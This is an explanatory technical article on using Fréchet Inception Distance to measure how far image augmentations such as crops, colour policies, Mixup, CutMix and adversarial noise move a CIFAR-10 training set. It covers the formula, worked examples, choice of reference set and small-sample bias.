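# Fréchet Inception Distance as a Measure of How Far Data Augmentation Moves a Training Set

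## What is measured when an augmented dataset is compared with the original

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ. A pretrained neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and covariance of those features between the two sets. Researchers designed it in 2017 to score image generators by comparing generated images with real ones, and it became the standard score for that purpose. Some researchers also use it to measure how far a training set moves from the original under data augmentation, which alters training images to produce more varied ones.

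Suppose a team trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, whose training set holds 50,000 colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. The team makes four altered versions of the training set: one with random crops and flips, one with shifted colours, one in which every picture blends two others, and one with faint noise computed to mislead a classifier. The blends look strangest to the eye, and the noise is barely visible. To find out which version moved furthest from the original, the team can compute the FID between each version and the original and rank the results. Whether the ranking answers the question depends on what "furthest" means and on which changes the Inception features capture.

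### The main kinds of augmentation

The mildest augmentations only flip or shift the image. The usual procedure for CIFAR-10 flips each image horizontally with probability one half, pads it with zeros and takes a random crop.

Colour changes often come as part of a policy, a list of operations with rules for applying them. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a search algorithm to choose from 16 operations, each with a probability and a strength. The algorithm's reward was the validation accuracy of a small network trained on the augmented data. On CIFAR-10 the search mostly chose colour operations, such as changes of contrast and brightness. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) dropped the separate search. For each image, it draws N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at one shared strength M. The list includes rotation, shear and translation,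 so a RandAugment set differs from the original in geometry as well as colour.

Mixing methods combine two training images. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, averages the pixels and the labels with the same weight:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j .$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are images, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, written as vectors with a 1 in the position of the image's class and 0 elsewhere. The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, almost every draw leaves one of the two images nearly intact, and when $\alpha$ is 1, all weights are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 1 on CIFAR-10 but got their gains on the much larger ImageNet with values between 0.1 and 0.4. The name "mixup" without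 a value of $\alpha$ therefore doesn't specify which augmented dataset is being compared.

CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and the mask $M$ is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 elsewhere. The rectangle has width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, for an image of width $W$ and height $H$, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. The labels mix as in Mixup. On a CIFAR-10 image, $\lambda = 0.75$ gives a 16-by-16 patch and a label that is three quarters one class and one quarter the other. The two methods are closer than they look: in the notation of Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, a mask filled with the constant $\lambda$ yields Mixup and a mask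 of zeros and ones yields CutMix. The pictures differ, though. Yun and colleagues call Mixup images locally ambiguous and unnatural, whereas a CutMix image is an ordinary photograph everywhere except along the seam.

An adversarial perturbation starts from a classifier $f$ and its loss $\ell$, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The simplest version takes one step uphill:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big).$$

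No pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, which the experimenter usually sets low enough that people do not notice the change. Stronger versions take many small steps and clip the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original after each one. The outcome depends on the classifier $f$, so teams with different classifiers get different augmented sets from the same photographs.

Style transfer repaints a photograph with the texture of another picture but keeps the photograph's layout. The best-known example is a stylised copy of ImageNet. Networks trained on it rely more on shape and less on texture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of how training affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs, groups stylisation with Mixup and CutMix as a training augmentation.

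The last family uses a generative model to produce new pictures of a class, often from a text prompt. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a method of this kind gave higher accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet than RandAugment, AutoAugment or CutMix. Measuring how far each image moved from its original and averaging the results works for crops or colour changes, but not for generated pictures, which have no original, or mixed pictures, which have two. This is one reason to compare whole sets.

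### Why anyone wants the distance

Early work assumed that a good augmentation produces a picture the camera could have taken. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, quote an early justification that the transformed data is "extremely close to the original data" and so amounts to having more of it. On this view, a smaller distance is better, and some methods for choosing an augmentation policy directly minimise the distance between augmented and clean data.

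Other researchers move the augmented data away from the original on purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe augmentation as drawing extra examples from a neighbourhood around each training image, which enlarges the region the training data covers. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, consider diverse and challenging variations of the source data key to making models cope with unfamiliar kinds of image. This approach improves accuracy at least some of the time. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 lost more than 15 percentage points of accuracy on images with a 16-pixel cutout, yet training on such images raised accuracy on the normal test set by more than 2 points.

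Moving the training data further from the original can still harm a model. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) describe a "distribution gap" between clean and augmented data and found that closing it at the end of training helps. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, 400 passes over augmented data followed by 50 over the originals gave a lower test loss than augmentation throughout. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derive a similar trade-off mathematically. They bound the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data by a sum of three terms: the divergence between the original and augmented distributions, the model's dependence on its particular training examples, and its sensitivity to the choice of augmentation. Larger transformations reduce the second term but increase the other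 two, so the best size lies in between. A reported distance therefore describes an augmentation without showing whether it is good or bad.

### Three senses of "out of distribution"

People may describe augmented images as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the distance is large. The term has at least three meanings, and an image can be OOD under one but not another.

One meaning of "out of distribution" is low density. The usual procedure, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes it, fits a probability model to the training images and flags a new image where the model's density is small. This fails with deep generative models, and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that the reason is that samples need not fall where density is highest. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the density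 peaks at the mean, but almost every draw lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If these were independent standard Gaussian variables, original images would lie about 55 units from the mean, and an equal blend of two of them would lie about 39 units from it. The blend would have a higher density than either original, but the distribution would almost never produce it. Real photographs are not Gaussian, but the example shows that a density threshold can accept the images the team finds strangest.

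"Out of distribution" (OOD) can also mean outside the support, the set of images that the distribution can produce at all. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes OOD inputs this way, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts everything outside the set of in-distribution inputs as OOD. What falls outside depends on whether the support is that of the training set or of the process that produced it. Taken literally, the training set's support is its 50,000 pictures, so a mirrored picture of a dog falls outside it. The process that produced those pictures could also have produced the mirrored one, since the dog could have faced the other way. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes "holes" in a training set, such as dog breeds that happen to be missing. An augmentation that lands in a hole produces an image that is missing from the training set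 but still belongs to its subject matter. A half-and-half blend of a dog and a ship is outside both supports, unless the process allows double exposures.

Most research on OOD detection uses a third meaning, a difference of class or content. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls this the mainstream view. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines an image as OOD when its true label is not among the training labels. By that definition, crops, colour changes, adversarial noise and style transfer produce no OOD images as long as they preserve the label, as they are designed to do. Mixup assigns labels such as half dog and half ship, which add no new class, though it is hard to say what the "true label" of such an image would be.

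Even here, the boundary is unclear. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) asks whether a sketch of a dog counts as OOD for a dataset that has a class "dog", and finds that benchmarks use inconsistent criteria. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls the definition "ultimately user-defined". That seems right, so anyone who uses the term needs to say which meaning they intend. Moreover, all three meanings apply to single images, while FID compares two sets of images.

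### Comparing images by learned features

Raw pixels are a poor basis for the comparison, because shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but nothing that a viewer cares about. FID instead uses features from Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects. To do this, the network had to learn features that vary with the content of a picture and much less with changes such as a small shift.

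Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, built Inception-v3 at Google to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is an image of 299 by 299 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged more than ninefold in each direction. Its last convolutional stage produces an 8-by-8 grid with 2,048 values at each position. A pooling layer condenses the grid into the single vector of 2,048 values that FID uses. A final layer converts that vector into class scores, which FID ignores. The network has fewer than 25 million parameters, and its top prediction was wrong for 21.2% of validation images, which was a very good result in 2015 but is modest by later standards. FID values are comparable only when they are computed with the same network, so the network's age matters less.

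### Where FID came from, and its first test

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They needed a way to measure whether the generated images were improving. The existing measure, the Inception Score, used Inception's class predictions for the generated images but no statistics of real images. Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Because it is impossible to check every function, they used only the means and covariances of the 2,048 features and took the distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances.

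In their first test, which involved no generator, they damaged images from CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, in six ways at increasing strength. They then computed the FID between the damaged images and the collection. The appendix gives the procedures, with $\alpha$ now standing for the strength of the damage.

| Disturbance | What Heusel and colleagues did | Values of $\alpha$ | Similar augmentation |
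|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blended each image $X$ with a noise image $N$: $(1-\alpha)X+\alpha N$ | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | Added noise; Mixup |
| Gaussian blur | Smoothed with a kernel of standard deviation $\alpha$ | 0, 1, 2, 4 | Blur |
| Black rectangles | Placed five at random, sized at $\alpha$ times the image size | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | Cutout, Random Erasing |
| Swirl | Twisted the image around its centre by an amount $\alpha$ | 0, 1, 2, 4 | Elastic distortion |
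| Salt and pepper | Turned a share $\alpha$ of pixels black or white | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Pixel noise |
| ImageNet contamination | Replaced a share $\alpha$ of the faces with ImageNet photographs | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | Adding images from another source |

Several of the distortions Heusel and colleagues used would pass for augmentations today. The noise distortion uses Mixup's pixel formula, with a noise image as the second image and $\lambda = 1-\alpha$. Adding the black rectangles is equivalent to applying Cutout several times. Random Erasing, which Lewy and Mańdziuk describe, differs mainly in filling a single rectangle with random values. The set-up also matches the team's problem, since Heusel and colleagues computed the reference statistics from all of CelebA and the statistics for distorted images from 50,000 images drawn at random from the same collection.

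FID rose with every increase in strength for all six disturbances. A distance derived from the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even fell as the disturbances grew stronger.

This is good evidence that FID puts different strengths of one alteration in the right order, at least over steps as coarse as these. It is much weaker evidence that FID correctly ranks different alterations against each other. The strength $\alpha$ is a blending weight for noise, a kernel width for blur and a share of pixels for salt and pepper, so the experiment had no common scale for deciding whether a given blur should count as further from the original than a given swirl. It also didn't test crops, flips, colour policies or adversarial perturbations. The 2017 test therefore gives the team with four versions of CIFAR-10 little evidence for ranking different kinds of alteration, which is what the team wants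 to do.

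## How FID is computed

FID turns the means and covariances of two sets of Inception features into one number. A team with four augmented versions of CIFAR-10 runs the original set and each augmented set through the Inception network once, then compares each augmented set with the original, which gives four FID values to rank.

### From images to means and covariances

Every image must first be resized to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3. Augmentation is applied before this step, at the resolution on which the classifier trains. Software usually handles the resizing. Lightning AI's *Frechet Inception Distance (FID)*, the documentation for the TorchMetrics version, states that all images are resized automatically, and code from PyTorch resizes them by bilinear interpolation. The interpolation method affects the result, so it must be the same for both sets.

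The network then processes each image, and the standard method keeps the 2,048 values from the last pooling layer. According to pytorch-fid's *FID Inception weights*, the original FID software uses Inception weights from December 2015, which differ from those supplied with PyTorch. The Ignite library uses different features by default. According to PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.gan.fid*, it takes the 1,000 class scores from the end of the network unless the user requests the 2,048 pooled values. TorchMetrics uses the pooled values by default but also accepts 64, 192 or 768 features from other layers. Scores computed with different weights or features are all labelled FID but are not comparable.

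For the CIFAR-10 training set, the result is a table with 50,000 rows, one per image, and 2,048 columns, one per feature. Write $x_i$ for row $i$ and $N$ for the number of rows. The program computes

$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad S=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^\top .$$

The mean $m$ holds the average of each feature. The covariance matrix $S$ has 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. For example, two features that both tend to be large in pictures of cars and small elsewhere have a positive covariance. Because the matrix is symmetric, it contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers. These are all estimated from a finite sample, so FID has an estimation error that depends on the number of images.

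The calculation uses nothing else about the images. FID ignores labels, so Mixup can affect the result only through its changes to the images. FID also ignores which original each augmented image came from. *fid.py*, the program FID's inventors published, accepts a file with a saved mean and covariance matrix in place of a folder of images, so the team doesn't have to reprocess the original set for each comparison.

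### The formula

Heusel and colleagues chose to fit Gaussians because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which means that it adds the least further structure. Let $m_1$ and $S_1$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the original set, and $m_2$ and $S_2$ those of the augmented set. Then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\underbrace{\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2}_{\text{mean term}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big)}_{\text{covariance term}} .$$

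The mean term is the sum, over all features, of the squared difference between the two averages. Small shifts in many features can add up to a large total. If an augmentation moves the average of each of the 2,048 features by 0.1, the mean term is 2,048 × 0.01, or about 20.5. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use this term as a separate measure, the "mean FID", in *MIND*, which proposes a replacement for FID.

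The covariance term compares how the features spread around their averages. $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\operatorname{Tr}(S_1)$ is the total variance of the original features. With a single feature and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the covariance term becomes

$$\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_1\sigma_2=(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 ,$$

the squared difference of the standard deviations. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2025), in *Quadratic Wasserstein distance between Gaussian laws revisited with correlation*, prove that much the same holds for any number of features. One can always rotate the axes of the feature space so that both sets have the same correlations along the new axes. The covariance term is then the sum, over those axes, of the squared differences between the two sets' standard deviations. It is zero only when the two covariance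 matrices are equal.

The exponent $1/2$ means a matrix square root, a matrix that gives $S_1S_2$ when multiplied by itself. Taking the square root of each entry gives the wrong answer, except for diagonal matrices. Many authors write $(S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2})^{1/2}$ instead, because $S_1S_2$ is generally not symmetric and the longer product is. Berthet and colleagues note that both versions give the same FID. The two products have the same eigenvalues, and the trace of the square root is the sum of the square roots of those eigenvalues.

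This root is the part of the calculation most prone to numerical error. Rounding can give its entries small imaginary parts. *fid.py* discards these if those on the diagonal are below about 0.001 and otherwise reports an error. If the root contains infinite or undefined values, the program adds 0.000001 to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices and tries again. Lightning AI describes the calculation as unstable and recommends 64-bit numbers instead of the default 32-bit ones.

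### A worked example with two features

Suppose that the network produced two features instead of 2,048. In the original set both have mean 0, and their variances are 4 and 1. In the augmented set the means are 1 and 0, and both variances are 1. The features are uncorrelated in both sets, so

$$m_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad S_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad m_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

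The mean term is $1^2+0^2=1$. The product $S_1S_2$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and its square root has 2 and 1, so the trace of the root is 3. The traces of $S_1$ and $S_2$ are 5 and 2, so the covariance term is $5+2-2\times 3=1$. The FID is the sum of the two terms, $1+1=2$.

The augmentation raised the first feature's average by one unit and halved its standard deviation, and each change contributes half of the FID of 2. An augmentation could also have an FID of 2 if it only moved the average by 1.41 units, or if it only changed the standard deviation. Reporting the two terms separately distinguishes these cases and requires no extra computation, since the program has to compute both anyway.

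Correlations matter too. Let both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but give them a correlation of 0.8 in the original set and −0.8 in the augmented set:

$$S_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_1S_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0\\0&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both diagonal entries of the square root of the product are 0.6, so its trace is 1.2 and the covariance term is $2+2-2\times 1.2=1.6$. Each feature has the same mean and variance in both sets, so the whole FID comes from the difference in how the features vary together.

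When the matrix square root calculation fails, the Ignite code instead uses a formula that includes only the variances on the diagonals of the two covariance matrices. In this example, that formula would return 0 instead of 1.6. Alfonsi and Jourdain's result implies that such a shortcut can make the covariance term too small but never too large.

### FID as the cost of moving one Gaussian onto the other

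The FID formula gives the solution to a transport problem. If each fitted Gaussian is pictured as a cloud of points in feature space, there are many ways to move the points of the first cloud so that they form the second. FID is the smallest possible average of the squared distances that the points travel, which is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians.

For two Gaussians the cheapest assignment is a simple one. If $S_1$ is invertible, a point $x$ goes to

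$$T(x)=m_2+A\,(x-m_1),\qquad A=S_1^{-1/2}\big(S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}S_1^{-1/2}.$$

The map shifts the cloud to match the means and stretches or squeezes it to match the covariances. In the first worked example, $A$ has 1/2 and 1 on its diagonal, so a point $(u,v)$ moves to $(1+u/2,\;v)$. A point with $u=2$ stays where it is, one with $u=0$ moves by one unit, and one with $u=-2$ moves by two. The squared displacement is $(1-u/2)^2$. Since $u$ has mean 0 and variance 4, its average is $1+4/4=2$, which agrees with the formula.

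FID is at most the average squared feature distance between photographs and their augmented copies, and it can be far smaller. Alfonsi and Jourdain's derivation shows that the formula gives a lower bound on the average squared distance under any pairing of two distributions, including the one that matches each photograph with its own copy. The pairing with the smallest average need not match them this way. For example, take a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, distributed symmetrically around 0, and an augmentation that reverses its sign. The average squared displacement per image is 4, but the distribution is unchanged, so the FID is 0. Similarly, if a set contains every photograph in both orientations, flipping all the images horizontally gives back the same set, so the FID is 0 even though the features of each image may change.

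With this inequality, FID is also informative when the features are not Gaussian, because the formula still gives a lower bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the actual feature distributions. Apart from estimation error, an FID of 30 means that this squared distance is at least 30, but a low FID sets no upper limit on it.

### Squares, roots and Fréchet's name

FID is a squared distance, although the notation often hides this. Heusel and colleagues put $d^2$ on the left of their formula and called $d$ the FID, but researchers report $d^2$. *fid.py* returns $d^2$ and describes it as "The Frechet Distance". Berthet and colleagues define FID as the squared distance. Ignite's documentation leaves out the square on the difference of the means, but the code below it includes it. Taking a square root at the end would give 1.41 instead of 2 for the first worked example.

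Taking the square root of FID doesn't change a ranking, but it does change the relative sizes. An augmentation with an FID of 40 has moved the fitted Gaussian twice as far as one with an FID of 10, not four times as far. The team also can't estimate the FID of a combined policy by adding the FIDs of its parts. If a crop raises the average of one feature by one unit and a colour change raises the same average by another unit, each step has an FID of 1, but the two together have an FID of 4.

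The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet never wrote about images or neural networks. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces two ideas that carry his name. In his doctoral thesis of 1906 Fréchet defined a distance between curves, which is still what "Fréchet distance" means in computational geometry. FID descends from a paper of 1957, in which he took up a proposal by Paul Lévy and defined a distance between two probability distributions of a single variable by minimising over all ways of pairing them. For two one-dimensional Gaussians, his squared distance comes to

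$$(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

D. C. Dowson and B. V. Landau extended this to Gaussians in several dimensions in 1982 and kept Fréchet's name. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) credits the closed form to four pairs of authors who published between 1982 and 1984. The same quantity later became standard in optimal transport theory under Wasserstein's name, and Heusel and colleagues mentioned both names when they adopted it. Wu considers either name defensible. The covariance term by itself is sometimes called the squared Bures distance.

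### When only part of the set is augmented

So far, every image in the augmented set has gone through the augmentation. In practice, a classifier often trains on a set in which only a share $p$ of the images is augmented, either because the policy applies an operation with a certain probability or because a team adds augmented images to the originals instead of replacing them. The FID of such a set can be much lower than that of a fully augmented one.

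Let $d=m_2-m_1$ be the shift in the mean caused by the augmentation. The mean of the combined set is

$$(1-p)\,m_1+p\,m_2=m_1+p\,d ,$$

so it moves by only a share $p$ of the full shift. The covariance has two sources. The spread within the two groups averages to $(1-p)S_1+pS_2$. The gap between the groups adds to this, because the originals are centred at $-p\,d$ from the combined mean and the augmented images at $(1-p)\,d$. Weighted by the size of each group, the gap contributes

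$$(1-p)\,p^2\,dd^\top+p\,(1-p)^2\,dd^\top=p(1-p)\,dd^\top ,$$

where $dd^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $d_id_j$. The covariance matrix of the combined set is therefore

$$S_p=(1-p)S_1+pS_2+p(1-p)\,dd^\top .$$

Take one feature with variance 1 in both groups and a shift of $d=2$. The combined variance is $1+4p(1-p)$, and the FID between the combined set and the original set is

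$$\mathrm{FID}(p)=4p^2+\Big(\sqrt{1+4p(1-p)}-1\Big)^2 .$$

| Share augmented, $p$ | Mean term | Covariance term | FID | $p$ times the full FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.10 | 2.35 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

Augmenting a tenth of the images yields less than 2% of the full FID, and augmenting half yields about 29%. The covariance term is also misleading here, because it is positive for every share of augmented images between 0 and 1 even though the augmentation itself does not change the spread. The term is positive because combining two groups with different means produces a wider spread than either group has alone.

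No fixed factor converts the FID of a combined set into that of the augmented images. If the feature has no variance within either group and the shift is still 2, the FID of the combined set is exactly $4p$, which gives 0.4 at $p=0.1$, almost six times the value in the table. However, the FID of the combined set is never more than $p$ times the FID of the augmented images alone. In the transport interpretation, this is because one way to turn the original distribution into the combined one is to leave a share $1-p$ of it in place and move only the rest. The mean squared distance moved is then $p$ times what it would be if the whole distribution were moved to that of the augmented images, and FID can't exceed the mean squared distance of any such plan.

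Small shares are hard to detect in practice. The smallest share of ImageNet photographs in Heusel and colleagues' test was 25%. Berthet and colleagues mixed much smaller shares of celebrity faces (1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10%) into a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet and repeated the comparison 512 times. With samples of 5,000 images or more, FID misordered the five shares more often than two rival measures did, one of which was Berthet and colleagues' own. This is probably partly because FID is low at small shares, so estimation error can easily hide the differences between its values.

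The FID of the augmented images alone measures how far the augmentation moves the images it changes. The FID of the combined set measures how far the classifier's training data has moved, so it depends on how often the augmentation is used as well as on its strength. In the example, one paper could report 4 and another 1.17 for the same augmentation, and both would be correct. An FID value should therefore be reported with the share $p$, and a ranking of augmentations should use FIDs computed the same way.

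## Setting up the comparison so that the number is interpretable

An FID of 8 can occur with or without augmentation. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) reports an FID of about 8.1 between samples of 10,000 unaltered images from the CIFAR-10 training and test sets. Comparing the training set with itself gives 0. The team with four augmented versions of CIFAR-10 therefore has to choose its reference, sample sizes and software before it can interpret any FID value.

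### Which originals to compare with

The simplest reference is the source images. The team augments all 50,000 training images and compares them with the originals, so the FID measures the change to this particular training set. An augmentation that does nothing gets exactly 0, and sampling error does not hide faint changes. However, each augmented image keeps the peculiarities of its source, which lowers the FID of any augmentation that edits images lightly. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a paper on editing images to change a classifier's decision, describes a "strong bias" in FID towards methods that barely alter the pixels. A slight colour change could even get a lower FID than a generator that produces perfect new CIFAR-10 photographs, because new photographs differ from the originals by chance. The source images would then be the wrong reference for ranking the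 two.

Comparing with a disjoint half of the originals removes this advantage. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* describes a procedure by Jeanneret and colleagues that splits the images into two halves, edits one, computes its FID against the untouched other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. For CIFAR-10, each half would have 25,000 images, preferably 2,500 from every class so that the class proportions match. Mixup and CutMix must take both of their images from the same half. Otherwise, some augmented images contain parts of reference images, and the FID is too low. The drawbacks of this design are that the sample is smaller and that an augmentation that does nothing no longer gets 0.

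The test set also shares no images with the training set. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) used the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test splits as references for this reason. A test-set reference suits a team that wants to know how closely its augmented images resemble the photographs it will test the classifier on. But CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, and any real difference between the training and test photographs affects every FID. If the unaugmented training set has a high FID against the test set, the cause is the reference or the sample size.

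The choice of reference set can even determine whether FID rises or falls. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found this when they increased the number of sampling steps in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. More steps raised its FID against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. About two thirds of that rise came from a single direction in feature space, along which the generated pictures moved towards simple compositions with one subject and away from COCO's busier scenes.

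The disjoint half is the fairest reference for a ranking that includes mixed or generated pictures. The source images suit narrower questions, such as which of two crop settings moves the training set further. FIDs computed against different references do not belong in the same ranking.

### What to put in the augmented set

The team should leave the originals out of the augmented set when ranking operations, because including them lowers the FID. If a drastic augmentation has an FID close to that of untouched images, originals may have been included by mistake.

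Random augmentations produce a different set on every run. Drawing one augmented version of each image keeps the augmented set the same size as the original. Pooling ten draws per image into one set of 500,000 averages out the randomness of the augmentation but adds no new photographs, so the set contains less independent information than its size suggests. Keeping the ten sets separate and reporting the mean and standard deviation of their FIDs is better. If the order of two augmentations changes between runs, the difference between them is too small to support a ranking.

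Some augmentations depend on a trained network, such as a classifier for adversarial perturbations or a generator for synthetic images, and randomness in training that network can also change the FID. For image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) separates the spread in FID when one trained model generates new images from the spread when training is repeated with new random seeds. The team should therefore retrain the network a few times as well, because repeated runs with a single network would make the result look more certain than it is.

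A fixed strength is enough if the question is about one training recipe. To rank kinds of augmentation, the team needs to test each at several strengths, since a strong colour change may well have a higher FID than a weak blend. This sweep also shows whether the sample is large enough to detect small steps. Berthet and colleagues blurred 64-pixel ImageNet pictures with kernels of standard deviation 0.2 to 1.0, and in another test added five squares to each picture at opacities from 5% to 20%. As in their test with celebrity faces, FID misordered the levels more often than their own measure did. If FID rises and falls between neighbouring strengths, a larger sample is the first thing to try.

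### Why small samples give high values

FID is biased upwards in small samples. If two sets come from the same distribution, the true FID is 0, but the estimate is a squared distance and cannot be negative, so its average is above 0. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

Most of the bias is in the covariance term. Take two sets of $n$ images each, both from a Gaussian with $d$ uncorrelated features of variance 1. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the two terms are on average

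$$\text{mean term}\approx\frac{2d}{n},\qquad \text{covariance term}\approx\frac{d^2}{2n}.$$

With 2,048 features and 10,000 images, the bias is about 0.4 in the mean term and 210 in the covariance term. The second is so large because each of the 2.1 million covariances has its own small random error. Inception features vary much less than this calculation assumes, so the real bias is a few points, but the mean term is still far more reliable in small samples. For disjoint samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, subtracting $\operatorname{Tr}(S_1)/n_1+\operatorname{Tr}(S_2)/n_2$ from the mean term removes all of its bias.

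The covariance matrix of $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$, because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. With 2,048 images or fewer, the matrix therefore has zero variance along some directions in feature space, even if real images vary along them. Berthet and colleagues point out that this makes the covariance term unreliable both numerically and statistically. This unreliability rules out an FID for a single class of CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images.

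Giving every augmentation the same number of images helps, but it does not make their biases equal. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that for $N$ generated images and a fixed reference, the average estimate is approximately

$$\mathrm{FID}_N\approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N},$$

where $K$ depends on the generator. A simple Gaussian case shows why. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in a reference whose statistics are exact and $\sigma_2$ in the augmented set. Then $K$ is approximately $\sigma_1\sigma_2d^2/4$. An augmentation that halves the spread of the features also halves the bias, which gives it an unfair advantage over one that leaves the spread alone.

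Such differences can reverse a ranking. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators with the same architecture and found that $N$ determined which had the lower FID. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which even samples of 50,000 reliably gave the wrong order. Repeating the calculation would not have exposed the error, because the estimates barely varied.

Researchers can compare FIDs from finite samples when the differences are large, although Chong and Forsyth conclude that they never should. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured the error for seven ImageNet generators. With 50,000 images per generator, the ordinary FID was off by 0.63 on average, with a standard deviation across generators of only 0.03. With 10,000 images, the figures were 3.59 and 0.13. Errors of this size would not change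 the order of two augmentations whose FIDs differ by 10. However, the seven generators all imitate the same photographs, so their covariances are probably more alike than those of a cropped set and a blended one.

### Correcting the bias

Chong and Forsyth's correction relies on the bias shrinking in proportion to $1/N$. They compute FID on 15 samples, with sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000 images, and fit a straight line to the values as a function of $1/N$. The line's value at $1/N=0$ estimates the FID of an infinitely large sample. *ArtFID* (2022), which proposes a measure for style transfer, applies this correction to stylised images and reports slightly better performance than with the uncorrected FID.

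Chen and colleagues established how accurately FID can be estimated when the features are Gaussian and the reference's mean and covariance are known. In the worst case, the ordinary estimator's bias scales as $d^2/n$, and a straight-line correction leaves a bias that scales as $d^3/n^2$. No method can achieve an error that scales better than $\sqrt{d/n}$, and their method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), reaches this limit. RTD makes a rough estimate of the covariance matrix from part of the sample, then uses the rest to estimate a series of corrections. They also propose VALE, which can fit a curve instead of a straight line and accounts for the greater noise in values from smaller samples.

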